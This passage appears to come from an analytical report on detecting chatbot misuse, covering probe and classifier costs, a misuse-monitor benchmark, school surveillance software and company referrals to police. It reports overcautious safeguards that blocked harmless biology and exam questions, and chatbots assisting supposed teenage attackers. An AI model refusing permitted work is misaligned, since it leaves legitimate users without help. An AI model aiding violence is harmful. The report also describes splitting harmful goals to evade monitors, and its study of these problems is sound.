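A high score means the activations resemble those from the harmful examples. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe for one open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). Even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

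A language-model reviewer is a general-purpose model that receives the conversation with written instructions and returns a verdict. A company can change what the reviewer looks for by rewriting the instructions, without training anything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says these reviewers also handle unfamiliar kinds of conversation better. But if the reviewer is as capable as the chatbot, checking every conversation could double the cost of the service.

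Companies can save money by running a cheap detector on everything and an expensive one only on doubtful cases. In Anthropic's system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier, and the final score combines the two. This costs about a fortieth as much as running the newer classifier on everything. Google researchers found that a probe made fewer errors when it passed the least certain 8% of cases to a language model, although the margin of error was wide.

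A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers. Combining a probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

### False alarms among ordinary users and specialists

Anthropic tested its system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, without letting it block anything. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the early version. If harmful queries are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, but the exact rate is unknown because nobody checked how many of the flagged queries were harmless.

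The company also paid people to try to defeat the system, and in about 1,700 hours they found one serious weakness. This was a demanding test against skilled attackers. A novice who types plain questions, as Livelsberger did, should be easier to catch if the questions fall within the classifier's subject. Livelsberger's questions fell outside it because this classifier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

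The 0.05% rate is also an average, and the rate could vary widely between users. If flags were spread randomly across queries, a user who sent 1,000 queries a year would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one that year. In practice, a toxicologist might get several in a week and a poet might never get one.

Kramár and colleagues measured such a difference for hacking by comparing detectors on ordinary coding prompts and on harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a famous data breach or questions from people taking security courses.

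| Detector | Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | Short attack requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewer | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as reviewer | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |

A flag from the probe has a likelihood ratio of about 130 when the harmless users are ordinary programmers (91.4% divided by 0.7%), but only about 14 when they are asking about security. The same flag is therefore much weaker evidence against a security student than against a random user, and a reviewer who sees only the score could easily overlook this.

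Google's researchers accepted this imbalance. In their overall measure of error, false alarms on ordinary prompts counted 25 times as much as those on harmless security questions. This weighting makes sense for a company when most of its users never ask about hacking, but the people who do ask get most of the false alarms. The figures come from test sets, and the rates in Google's public products may differ.

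### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to accept many more false alarms from its classifiers. The model was unusually good at hacking and biology, so the company set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests because some of them look probably safe.

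At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. They triggered far more often in biology, because the company had blocked almost the whole subject. A tester using the name seconds0 gave 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 that month. The safeguards blocked none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security, but 43 of the 60 on biology, chemistry, medicine and virology. They blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, compared with 11 of the 15 on virology. The sample is small, but it suggests that the classifier's decisions depended on the subject and very little on how dangerous the question was.

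Independent benchmarks were affected too. Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own tests. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reported about 60% fewer interventions per session by the hacking safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that let the model look for software vulnerabilities. The Fable 5.1 system card adds that the model's classifiers are still more likely to be triggered than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

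Anthropic did not publish how often the original classifier blocked harmless requests, so these percentages measure improvement but not the resulting false-positive rate. For example, if the original classifier blocked 70% of harmless biology questions, an 85% cut would still leave about 10% blocked.

Such rates would be unacceptable if each flag led to a call to the police. The cost rule allows many more false alarms here because a flagged user usually just gets an answer from a weaker Claude model.

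### A benchmark for misuse monitors

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tests how a detector's performance depends on what it reads. The benchmark contains about 6,200 artificial records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. In some records, the user divides a harmful goal into requests that look innocent one at a time. In others, a stranger hides a harmful instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. Only the first kind involves a dangerous user, so only those records are relevant here.

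The researchers tested 17 versions of a monitor, most of them language models with different instructions. Each monitor read the record as it unfolded and scored how suspicious it was, usually from 1 to 10. The researchers then set each threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 10% of the harmless records.

Google's open model Gemma 4 flagged 78% of the tasks with divided requests when it read only the agent's current message, and 96% when it read the whole conversation so far. This is the best evidence yet that a system should have scored Livelsberger's hour of questions together. However, his questions didn't involve an agent carrying out a plan, so the gain for an ordinary chat could be smaller.

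A false-positive rate of 10% is 200 times the rate at which Anthropic's system flagged real queries. Even with 96% sensitivity, a flag has a likelihood ratio of only about 10. Such a classifier could help an employer check a few hundred agents, but on a public chatbot, false positives would far outnumber flags on the rare user planning harm.

The benchmark also tests when the monitor raises its first flag. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful act and the completion of the goal. The best monitor's first flag was well timed in only half of the tasks with divided requests. Most badly timed flags were early, often during preparation. An early flag is a nuisance to a company that wants its agents to work without interruption, but it might be welcome to someone trying to stop an attack. It still needs a basis in the text, and one of the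 21 early flags the researchers inspected came before anything harmful had happened.

The purpose of the monitor matters even more when the agent refuses. The researchers copied the harmful records and changed them so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of these copies. The researchers counted these flags as false positives because the agent had done nothing wrong, but the user had still asked for something harmful. A company that wants to know whether a user is dangerous should keep that evidence, while one that only wants to stop harmful output can ignore it, so the two can't rely on the same false-positive rate.

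The benchmark leaves out probes, real users and people who try to avoid detection. One model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated most of their tools, and AI raters marked where the harm began in the divided tasks. Another model marked 40 of the records again and chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of them. None of the tasks involves a lonely or angry person talking about killing someone, so the results don't measure how well a monitor would have judged Van Rootselaar's conversations.

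### Ten chatbots and a supposed school shooter

The test that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published in March 2026 covered plans for violence, but it examined only the chatbots' replies. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reported that the researchers used accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and tested 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. The scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings of religious buildings, some in the United States and others in Europe.

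On average, the chatbots enabled violence about three-quarters of the time and discouraged it in 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Security Management reported that Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. Claude and Snapchat's My AI both refused most of the time, but only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence.

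Gizmodo considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. The reported figures cover only supposed attackers, so a chatbot that refused every question about guns, politicians and school buildings would have scored perfectly, even if it was useless to hunters, voters and parents. The test therefore gives a rough idea of sensitivity but does not measure the false-positive rate.

A biology test in *BioFirewall* (2026) shows why both are needed. The researchers asked models to screen 100 sequences standing in for toxins and 100 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the toxin stand-ins but also 37 of the harmless sequences, so a refusal had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Testing only the toxin stand-ins would have made Sonnet 5 look much more discerning than it was. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, refusing 71 toxin stand-ins and 18 harmless sequences, a ratio of about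 4. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the sequences.

The chatbot test also covered older models. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all moved to newer ones since December 2025, and OpenAI announced only in October 2026 that it could end violent chats and give more cautious answers after warning signs. Repeating the test now, with questions from harmless teenagers mixed in, would show whether the newer models are better at telling users apart or just refuse more often.

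### The gap between skill and task

A novice might reveal misuse by asking for something far beyond the skill he shows. Someone who doesn't know how to run a program has no obvious professional reason to want working ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. A detector could estimate the user's skill from his vocabulary, his mistakes and what he needs explained, then compare it with the skill the task normally requires. This needs no pattern history, so it could work on a first conversation.

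Anthropic's threat reports in 2025 described a user with limited technical skills who built increasingly advanced malware with Claude's help, and a criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have built its central parts without the model. Both were novices in the sense used here, but their misuse was not one-off. They worked on their products over time, and the ransomware seller advertised to customers, so investigators had much more to find than one conversation.

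The reports also can't show how useful the gap is as a warning sign, because they describe only people whom Anthropic caught. The gap is extremely common among harmless users, since people use chatbots largely to do things they couldn't do alone, such as writing a contract or building a website. A nurse retraining for a job in computer security will ask elementary questions and then ask to see how an attack works. Chemistry students and hobbyists who collect old computer viruses do much the same.

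Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask for help with an attack tool in a month. Ten of them mean to use it on a victim, and nine of those ten are beginners. If 4,000 of the harmless people are also beginners, flagging people by the skill gap would select 4,009 people, nine of them dangerous. The likelihood ratio is a little over 2, which is weaker than many of the warning signs in the studies of lone attackers.

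Other details may separate these groups better. Students often want to know why something works and will accept an exercise on a practice system. A person with a victim in mind may care only about whether the tool works, and may mention a real target, such as a company or a former partner. Each detail has exceptions. Many hobbyists, for example, want finished code without an explanation. A real target is probably the most informative detail, but it is evidence of intent rather than inexperience, and would be just as alarming from an expert.

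A student's questions usually become more advanced over weeks, while those of someone who wants a single result may never advance. A detector could use this difference to assess a returning user but not a newcomer, because there is no baseline from earlier conversations.

Skill is hard to estimate from text. Livelsberger had served 19 years in the Army, but his questions didn't show it. Experts often type short, careless questions because they already know what the answer should look like, and a scientist writing in a second language may seem less capable than she is. A detector that treated clumsy writing as a warning sign would flag more people who write in a second language or have little schooling.

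The gap may be more useful for deciding what to answer than whom to suspect. Detailed instructions add little to what an expert can do but may give a beginner a new ability. Withholding them from a dangerous beginner therefore prevents more harm than withholding them from a dangerous expert, even if any given beginner is very unlikely to be dangerous. But honest beginners also gain the most from the help. A chatbot could limit what they lose by explaining the principle without providing the working tool, which would satisfy many students but few attackers.

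### Verified access for professionals

A conversation can't show whether a user has permission to do what he describes. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Destructive software is prohibited, while education and fixing known flaws are benign. High-risk dual use covers penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems. This work looks like crime, and its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. Anyone can claim to have a client's permission, so the claim has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

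Under verified access, professionals apply to the company, which checks who they are outside the conversation. The model then follows looser rules for their work. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Members of the life sciences programme can use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, with safeguards designed for professional research. All the other safeguards stay in place.

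Verifying professionals reduces false alarms by removing harmless people who often look dangerous. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 harmless users for each dangerous one, and 600 of those harmless users are professional biologists or security staff. If the company verifies all 600, a flag on anyone else is about 2.5 times as likely to be correct, even with the same classifier. Only about one in 400 of the remaining flags would be for a dangerous person, but human reviewers would have 60% fewer conversations to read.

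Verification can't establish that a person is harmless. A trained chemist with a clean record and a respectable employer could pass any reasonable check, so a company that loosens its safeguards for verified users still has to monitor them.

Much of the burden falls on legitimate users who lack the right credentials. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic was trying to widen access in the US and abroad. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists and security teams to apply for the newer model, but it still describes access for a set of vetted organisations. An independent researcher, a retired chemist or a small foreign laboratory may do good work but have nobody to vouch for it.

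Anthropic offers discounted subscriptions for scientists, but says an applicant must be a principal investigator, meaning the head of a research group, or the equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution. The investigator can add other members of their lab. If the verification programmes used a similar rule, a doctoral student's access would depend on a supervisor, and someone between jobs would have no access.

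When a classifier blocks an unverified user's request, a weaker model usually answers instead. But Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells people doing security work to expect frequent switches, and advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology. Users may have to pay for some blocked requests, including biology requests that get no answer from Fable at all. A file or search result can also trigger a block, so a sentence in an uploaded textbook might block a student's request.

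As more professionals join these programmes, beginners will make up a larger share of the harmless people whom the classifiers flag. Students and people changing careers look most like novice misusers and are the least likely to have an employer or a professional record to show. Universities and training companies could vouch for their own students, but classifiers would still have to judge hobbyists who are teaching themselves by the conversation alone.

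## School monitoring software and the cost of false alarms

American schools have used classifiers for years to scan pupils' writing, searches and emails for signs that they might hurt themselves or someone else. The software resembles a chatbot company's search for first-time misusers more closely than Prevent does, because it covers every pupil, including those nobody has worried about, while the police in Prevent wait for a referral.

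Brookings' *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* cites a survey in which 88% of teachers said their school used some kind of activity monitoring. Bryan and Lurye's 2025 investigation for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, reported that about 1,500 school districts used software from one company, Gaggle, to track roughly 6 million pupils.

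### From a pupil's laptop to the police

Gaggle's algorithm scans school laptops day and night, and personal devices whenever a pupil logs in to a school account. When it finds a possible sign of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to human reviewers. If they think it may be serious, the company alerts the school, by telephone if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases when nobody at the school answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the pupil. Otherwise the school decides what to do. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases.

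Other monitoring companies may not use human reviewers. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Twelve companies said they monitored pupils around the clock, but only six mentioned a human review team. O'Daffer and colleagues counted Gaggle among the companies without one, perhaps because its website did not describe its reviewers clearly. Gaggle calls its reviewers trained safety professionals, but students in Lawrence, Kansas, allege in a lawsuit that the company outsources the work to contractors, according to the AI Incident Database.

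The police sometimes receive an alert before anyone at the school has read it. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, 37% of teachers whose schools monitored pupils outside school hours said that alerts went directly to the police. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, found that many schools arrange this for suicide alerts at weekends and on holidays, when no staff are available. Schools usually do this to get help quickly, but the officer who arrives may know nothing about the pupil except the flagged words.

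### How many alerts were false

Software companies don't disclose their error rates, so the best figures come from school records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports the Associated Press's analysis of records from Lawrence, where Gaggle's software alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. In one photography class, the software wrongly flagged pupils' pictures as nudity and deleted them from their school accounts. Natasha Torkzaban, who later joined the lawsuit, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

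A positive predictive value of about one-third is far better than any in the polygraph calculation, mainly because the problems the software looks for are much more common than spies. The Lawrence figure covers every kind of alert, and officials could count an alert as real if it revealed bullying or a pupil who needed someone to talk to. The share for planned attacks alone must be much lower. Gaggle flagged nearly 800 documents for threats of violence in Vancouver, a district of about 22,000 pupils, where even one pupil planning a mass shooting would be very unusual.

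The number of alerts also depends heavily on the settings and on who counts them. In a single year, alerts flagged nearly 2,200 Vancouver pupils, about 10% of the total, and about one in four pupils at the district's arts school. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, or about one a year for every 800 pupils. Polk's rate is probably lower because its safety officers counted only the alerts that reached them, not because Vancouver's pupils are so much more troubled.

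The New Franklin district in Missouri has the opposite problem of too many alerts. According to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, a free program called Bark has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts there since 2022 for about 400 pupils, an average of at least 500 each. The district's technology director, Jackie Starke, looks for patterns and prioritizes certain pupils when they trigger another alert. This is a sensible way to handle an impossible workload, but it relies on pattern history, so a pupil who writes one alarming sentence after years without an alert could easily be given the lowest priority.

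### Evidence that the software helps

Tracy Clements, a school counsellor in Neosho, Missouri, had no interest in monitoring software when a company offered her district an early version. Within weeks, it alerted her that a pupil had searched for how much of a medicine would kill someone. She could not reach the parents, so she drove to the pupil's home, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table. Clements arranged help and "cried the whole way home". She came to believe that the software finds distress earlier than other methods because "kids are more honest with Google".

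School officials in Lawrence also say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Staff in the Highline district near Seattle say a pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to ask them for help, knowing that they read the alerts. Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, surveyed 217 parents who had received a suicide risk alert from a phone app. About 32% first learned of the risk that way, and 72% said the alert had brought them closer to their child. However, the survey left out parents whom the alert had not worried at all, so its results cover only responses to convincing alerts and can't be used to estimate how many alerts are false.

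Neosho had averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted the software, called GoGuardian Beacon, and then had none for four years. If the old rate had continued and the deaths were independent, the chance of four years without one would be about 1 in 3,000 (e⁻⁸). But suicides tend to cluster, and a district is most likely to look for new tools after an unusually bad period. Neosho had also set up a community mental health task force and taught pupils how to cope and where to get help, and Clements does not give the software all the credit.

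The nearest thing to a controlled evaluation is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint that compared 65 American counties with sustained use of Beacon with 1,236 others. Suicide rates among young people were similar in the two groups before the pandemic, but in 2021–22 the average was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that changed equally everywhere, but not of something that changed mainly in the Beacon counties, such as a task force like Neosho's. The preprint includes the caveat that "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian (2025) wrote "We analyzed" in its summary, which suggests that the company took part in the study.

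In September 2025 GoGuardian made a bolder claim with less support, announcing that Beacon had "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm". According to the footnote, this is the number of students about whom Beacon had alerted schools. By the same method, all 1,200 of Gaggle's alerts in Lawrence would count as cases of prevented harm, including the alerts triggered by homework.

RAND's researchers reviewed the existing evidence and interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others. According to K-12 Dive, they reported that monitoring could be one useful way to prevent suicide, though people worried about its accuracy and about pupils' data. In a TIME essay, *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide*, Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024) were more critical. They pointed out that no study had followed up flagged pupils to see whether they were at risk,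 or counted the at-risk pupils the software missed. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate the software's sensitivity or false-positive rate.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns suicide. It gives some reason to think scanning can help children in distress, but very little reason to think it stops attacks on other people.

### The cost to a pupil who is wrongly flagged

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee were teasing her about her tanned skin in a chat linked to their school email accounts. They called her Mexican, which she is not. When one asked what she was doing on Thursday, she joked about killing all the Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over.

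According to a lawsuit by the girl's parents, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court later confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychologist's assessment. Two years later, her mother said the girl was doing better but still terrified of meeting one of the officers who arrested her.

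Taken alone, the girl's message looks worse than much of what real attackers have written. It named a group of victims and a day, whereas Van Rootselaar's first account apparently gave no date. A referral rule that counted such details could have ranked the joke as more urgent. A reviewer who read the messages just before it would have seen that she was answering her friends' teasing.

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished the school had treated the message as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against them to the police immediately, so staff may have felt they had no choice. A company that sends alerts has little control over what the recipient does with them, and the same would be true of a chatbot company that reported a user to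 the police.

In Polk County, the roughly 500 alerts led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to order these examinations for people who may be a danger to themselves or others. Some of the children may have been in serious danger, but the figures don't show how many. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the civil-rights group Southern Poverty Law Center, said many children remember such an examination as traumatic. A false alarm that leads to one could therefore harm a child's mental health, which the software is meant to protect.

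Monitoring can also expose private information unrelated to any danger. Vancouver's schools accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents. Screenshots in them had revealed to school officials that at least six pupils were gay or transgender, or were struggling with their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. In 2023, the board voted to stop using Gaggle.

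### The cost to staff and to everyone who writes less freely

Vancouver's contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 for three school years. That is low per pupil, at about $5 a year, but the total is roughly the cost of employing one more counsellor, and it doesn't include the time staff spend on alerts. Boudreaux told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts would not prevent suicides in a school with too few counsellors. Monitoring also takes up police time. In CDT's survey, 44% of teachers said monitoring had led officers to contact pupils.

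Staff can also start using the alerts for other purposes, such as discipline. Education Week (2022) reported that 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring software said it had helped identify pupils for discipline, while 54% said it had connected pupils with a counsellor, therapist or social worker. RAND's researchers heard of a school that suspended a pupil with a mental health problem instead of offering counselling.

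The most widespread harm is to pupils who never trigger an alert. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped using her school laptop to look up anything personal, even questions about her period, after she found out about Gaggle. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. In CDT's survey, about half of pupils agreed that they did not share their true thoughts because someone might be monitoring them, and about 80% said they were more careful online. More than six in ten pupils with a learning difference or physical disability were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts under monitoring.

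CDT based these figures on self-reports from samples of 400 to 460 pupils, without a comparison group at unmonitored schools. Being more careful online can also be good if it means pupils send fewer cruel messages. Still, even half the reported effect would involve millions of children.

Self-censorship also makes detection worse. The Vancouver counsellor said Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that pupils "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". If half of the pupils in danger stop writing about it on school accounts, a classifier that catches 90% of those who still do will find only 45% of all pupils in danger. Pupils who avoid the school account may also lose a way of asking for help, as the pupil in Highline did.

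### Unequal errors and unequal punishment

Researchers have good evidence that monitoring affects some groups more than others, but nobody has published false-positive rates for each group. O'Daffer and colleagues listed higher false-positive rates for Black students as a possible harm but did not measure them. The Pitch cited an American Civil Liberties Union report that found that tools for detecting hate speech and cyberbullying disproportionately flag posts by Black students, and that algorithms are worse at recognising Black dialects. A classifier trained mostly on standard English could misclassify a friendly insult as a threat.

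Paige and colleagues described a 2023 study in which school software consistently flagged material about race, gender and sexual orientation, including searches for Malcolm X and the Gay Men's Chorus of Washington. Early that year, Gaggle announced it would stop flagging words like "gay" and "lesbian". This probably removed many false alarms, but in some districts the words had already been on the list for years.

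Surveys mostly measure what happens after a flag. In CDT's 2024 survey, 55% of LGBTQ+ pupils said they or someone they knew had got into trouble over flagged activity, compared with 41% of other pupils. Among pupils with a formal plan for a disability, 33% got into trouble for how they responded to staff about a flag, compared with 27% of those without one. Education Week (2023) reported that special education teachers, and teachers at schools that receive federal funding for poorer pupils, were more likely to know of a pupil whom police had contacted after an alert.

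These gaps could exist even if the software made no more mistakes about these groups than about other pupils. Gay and transgender pupils have higher rates of depression and suicidal thoughts, so even a perfectly accurate detector would flag them more often. Staff may also punish some pupils more harshly for the same message. To separate these explanations, a school would have to record, for every alert, the pupil's group, whether the concern was real and what staff did next.

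Monitoring software can harm some pupils more than others even when its classifier is equally accurate for everyone, because some pupils are monitored more. A poorer pupil who has only the school's laptop will probably write far more on it than a classmate with a computer at home, and so will get more false alarms. Families who refuse monitoring often have to supply their own computer, so the pupils most exposed to the software are the ones least able to opt out.

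### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot companies can expect false alarms from the same sources, since people also ask chatbots for help with essays, stories and jokes. Since the summer of 2025, Beacon has scanned pupils' chats with ChatGPT and Gemini on school devices. A teenager's message may now pass through two detection systems with different thresholds, one that sends alerts to a school counsellor and another that sends them to reviewers at OpenAI or Google.

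The biggest difference between a school and a chatbot company is that a school knows the pupil and can talk to them first. When Gaggle flagged a short story with a mildly violent scene by Bryn Foster, a pupil at Vancouver's arts school, she was called to the principal's office. She thought this was "a bit much", but a teacher who knows a pupil can clear up such a mistake in minutes. A Vancouver counsellor said that alerts helped her get to know pupils she had not met. Because a conversation takes so little time, a school can reasonably accept two false alarms for every real one. A chatbot company has no counsellor to talk to the user, and if it reports an adult, a police officer may be the first person to ask what the words meant.

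The arrest of a girl in Florida shows what can happen when a technology company alerts law enforcement without going through the school. Her lawyer, Shahar Pasch, said she had joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected it, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours.

A chatbot can at least ask the user whether an alarm is false. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a wellness chatbot for schools that responds to a possible risk by telling the pupil it is concerned and asking, "did I get that right?" If the pupil says yes and confirms a severe problem, the chatbot gives crisis information and notifies school staff. If the pupil says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm. Asking could clear up many misunderstandings about homework and fiction. Someone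 planning an attack would probably also say no and would learn that he had been flagged, but a clinician would still read the chat. A public chatbot could easily ask the same question. Following up on a yes would be harder, because the company has no staff who can find the user that afternoon.

Outsiders can also check a public school more easily than a private company. The Associated Press could calculate the share of Lawrence's alerts that were non-issues because Kansas law gives the public access to school records. Even so, the district resisted disclosure. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* reports that it quietly replaced Gaggle with similar software. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the district had not acted in good faith when it failed to answer the students' records requests on time, and it must now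 pay them about $113,000 in legal fees and costs, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*. Open-records laws do not apply to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so a journalist who wanted the same figure for chatbots would have to rely on what the companies chose to publish or a court made them disclose.

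## Reports of chatbot users to the police in 2026

AI companies can keep their records private, but arrest reports and police statements often become public. In the second half of 2026, such documents helped reveal several cases in which a company had reported a user to the police. OpenAI had decided not to report Van Rootselaar in June 2025.

### Three threats typed to Claude

At least three of Anthropic's referrals have become public. The earliest was in August, when a user in San Francisco allegedly threatened the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The allegation appears in Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), a commentator's article and so weaker evidence than a court document.

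*Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) summarises the arrest report for a 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs. According to the report, she wrote to Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office right away. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, and human reviewers read them and alerted the police.

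*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home. She was in custody less than five days after her first message, since the arrest took place in September. She is charged with making written threats of violence, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, said she had told officers that she used Claude like a "diary". Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK published *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) on 5 October.

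The third user, a man in his forties, lives in Namyangju, near Seoul. On 24 November he told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and also threatened to send explosives by courier. According to a Chinese newspaper article based on Korean press reports, 环球时报's *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), Anthropic gave the conversation and his user information to the FBI. The FBI told the Korean police, who traced him through his IP address.

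Officers went to his home on 2 December, with a special police unit standing by. They told the news agency AFP that they wanted to check for explosives or "other hazardous materials", according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). They found none. The man said he had disliked Claude's answers, lost his temper and made a joke. The police concluded he posed no real danger and have not opened a formal case.

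Brinsa's main criticism, written before the Korean case became public, is that Anthropic has published no threshold for such referrals. The closest thing to one is a passage in its support documents, which Dellinger quotes. Anthropic normally gives user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, but it makes an exception if it believes that an emergency may result in "imminent physical harm or death" and that disclosing the data immediately may prevent it. Anthropic does not explain there how reviewers decide whether an angry sentence amounts to an emergency.

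Two of the three users allegedly threatened Anthropic or its chief executive. This may be because people who are angry with a chatbot tend to threaten the company that makes it. Anthropic's reviewers may also take threats to their colleagues more seriously than threats to strangers. Three cases are too few to tell, but a company could test the second explanation by giving its reviewers the same threat with different targets and comparing their decisions.

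### Why an explicit threat does not settle intent

Explicit threats are about the easiest sign of violence to detect in a single conversation. A classifier can recognise a sentence about shooting up a sheriff's office without any pattern history, and a reviewer does not have to infer the intent from separate questions, unlike in Livelsberger's case. The Florida messages mentioned a target, a means and a time, all of which OpenAI's old criteria apparently required.

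Real threats are hard to identify because people who don't mean a threat use the same words as people who do. OpenAI acknowledged in its April statement that users bring fear and anger to ChatGPT and talk about violence in fictional, political and personal ways. It trains the model to distinguish such talk from real threats, but a two-line outburst provides very little context for doing so.

The Florida messages could support opposite conclusions. The woman allegedly wrote that she would attack "right now", and she was still sending messages 20 hours later. A reviewer could have decided that she was venting, because no attack had followed, or that she was getting closer to an attack, because she now claimed to have a gun. Anthropic could not check whether she had bought a gun, as police can, so it had a good reason to refer the question to them, even if she did not intend to use a gun.

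People's explanations to the police are also weak evidence. An innocent person would probably say that the threat was a joke or a diary entry, but so would someone who had been planning an attack, so the explanation has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A search of the home that finds nothing incriminating is better evidence of innocence, although it would not rule out someone who had only begun to plan.

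A threat typed to a chatbot also differs from the threats in the research on attackers, which were made to the target, the police or someone else. A person who treats Claude as a diary may not expect anybody to read the threat. It could therefore be more candid than a public threat, or less serious, because people write in diaries about things they would never do. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. A court may also have to decide whether a message to a machine legally counts as a threat.

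A company could achieve little by reporting threats alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose, as before, that 100 of a billion users were planning attacks in a given year. If 20 of them typed an explicit threat, and so did 20,000 people who were angry or joking, only about one in 1,000 people who typed a threat would be planning an attack. A company that reported everyone who typed a threat would still miss the other 80 planners.

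Delay is another problem when the user lives abroad. The Korean police arrived eight days after the message. 环球时报 reported that Anthropic acted promptly, so much of the delay probably came later, as the information passed through two national police organisations. If the man had meant to send a bomb, he could have posted it before the police arrived. Livelsberger's attack came five days after his questions to ChatGPT, so an eight-day referral would have come too late to prevent it.

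### Detailed plans and ordinary questions

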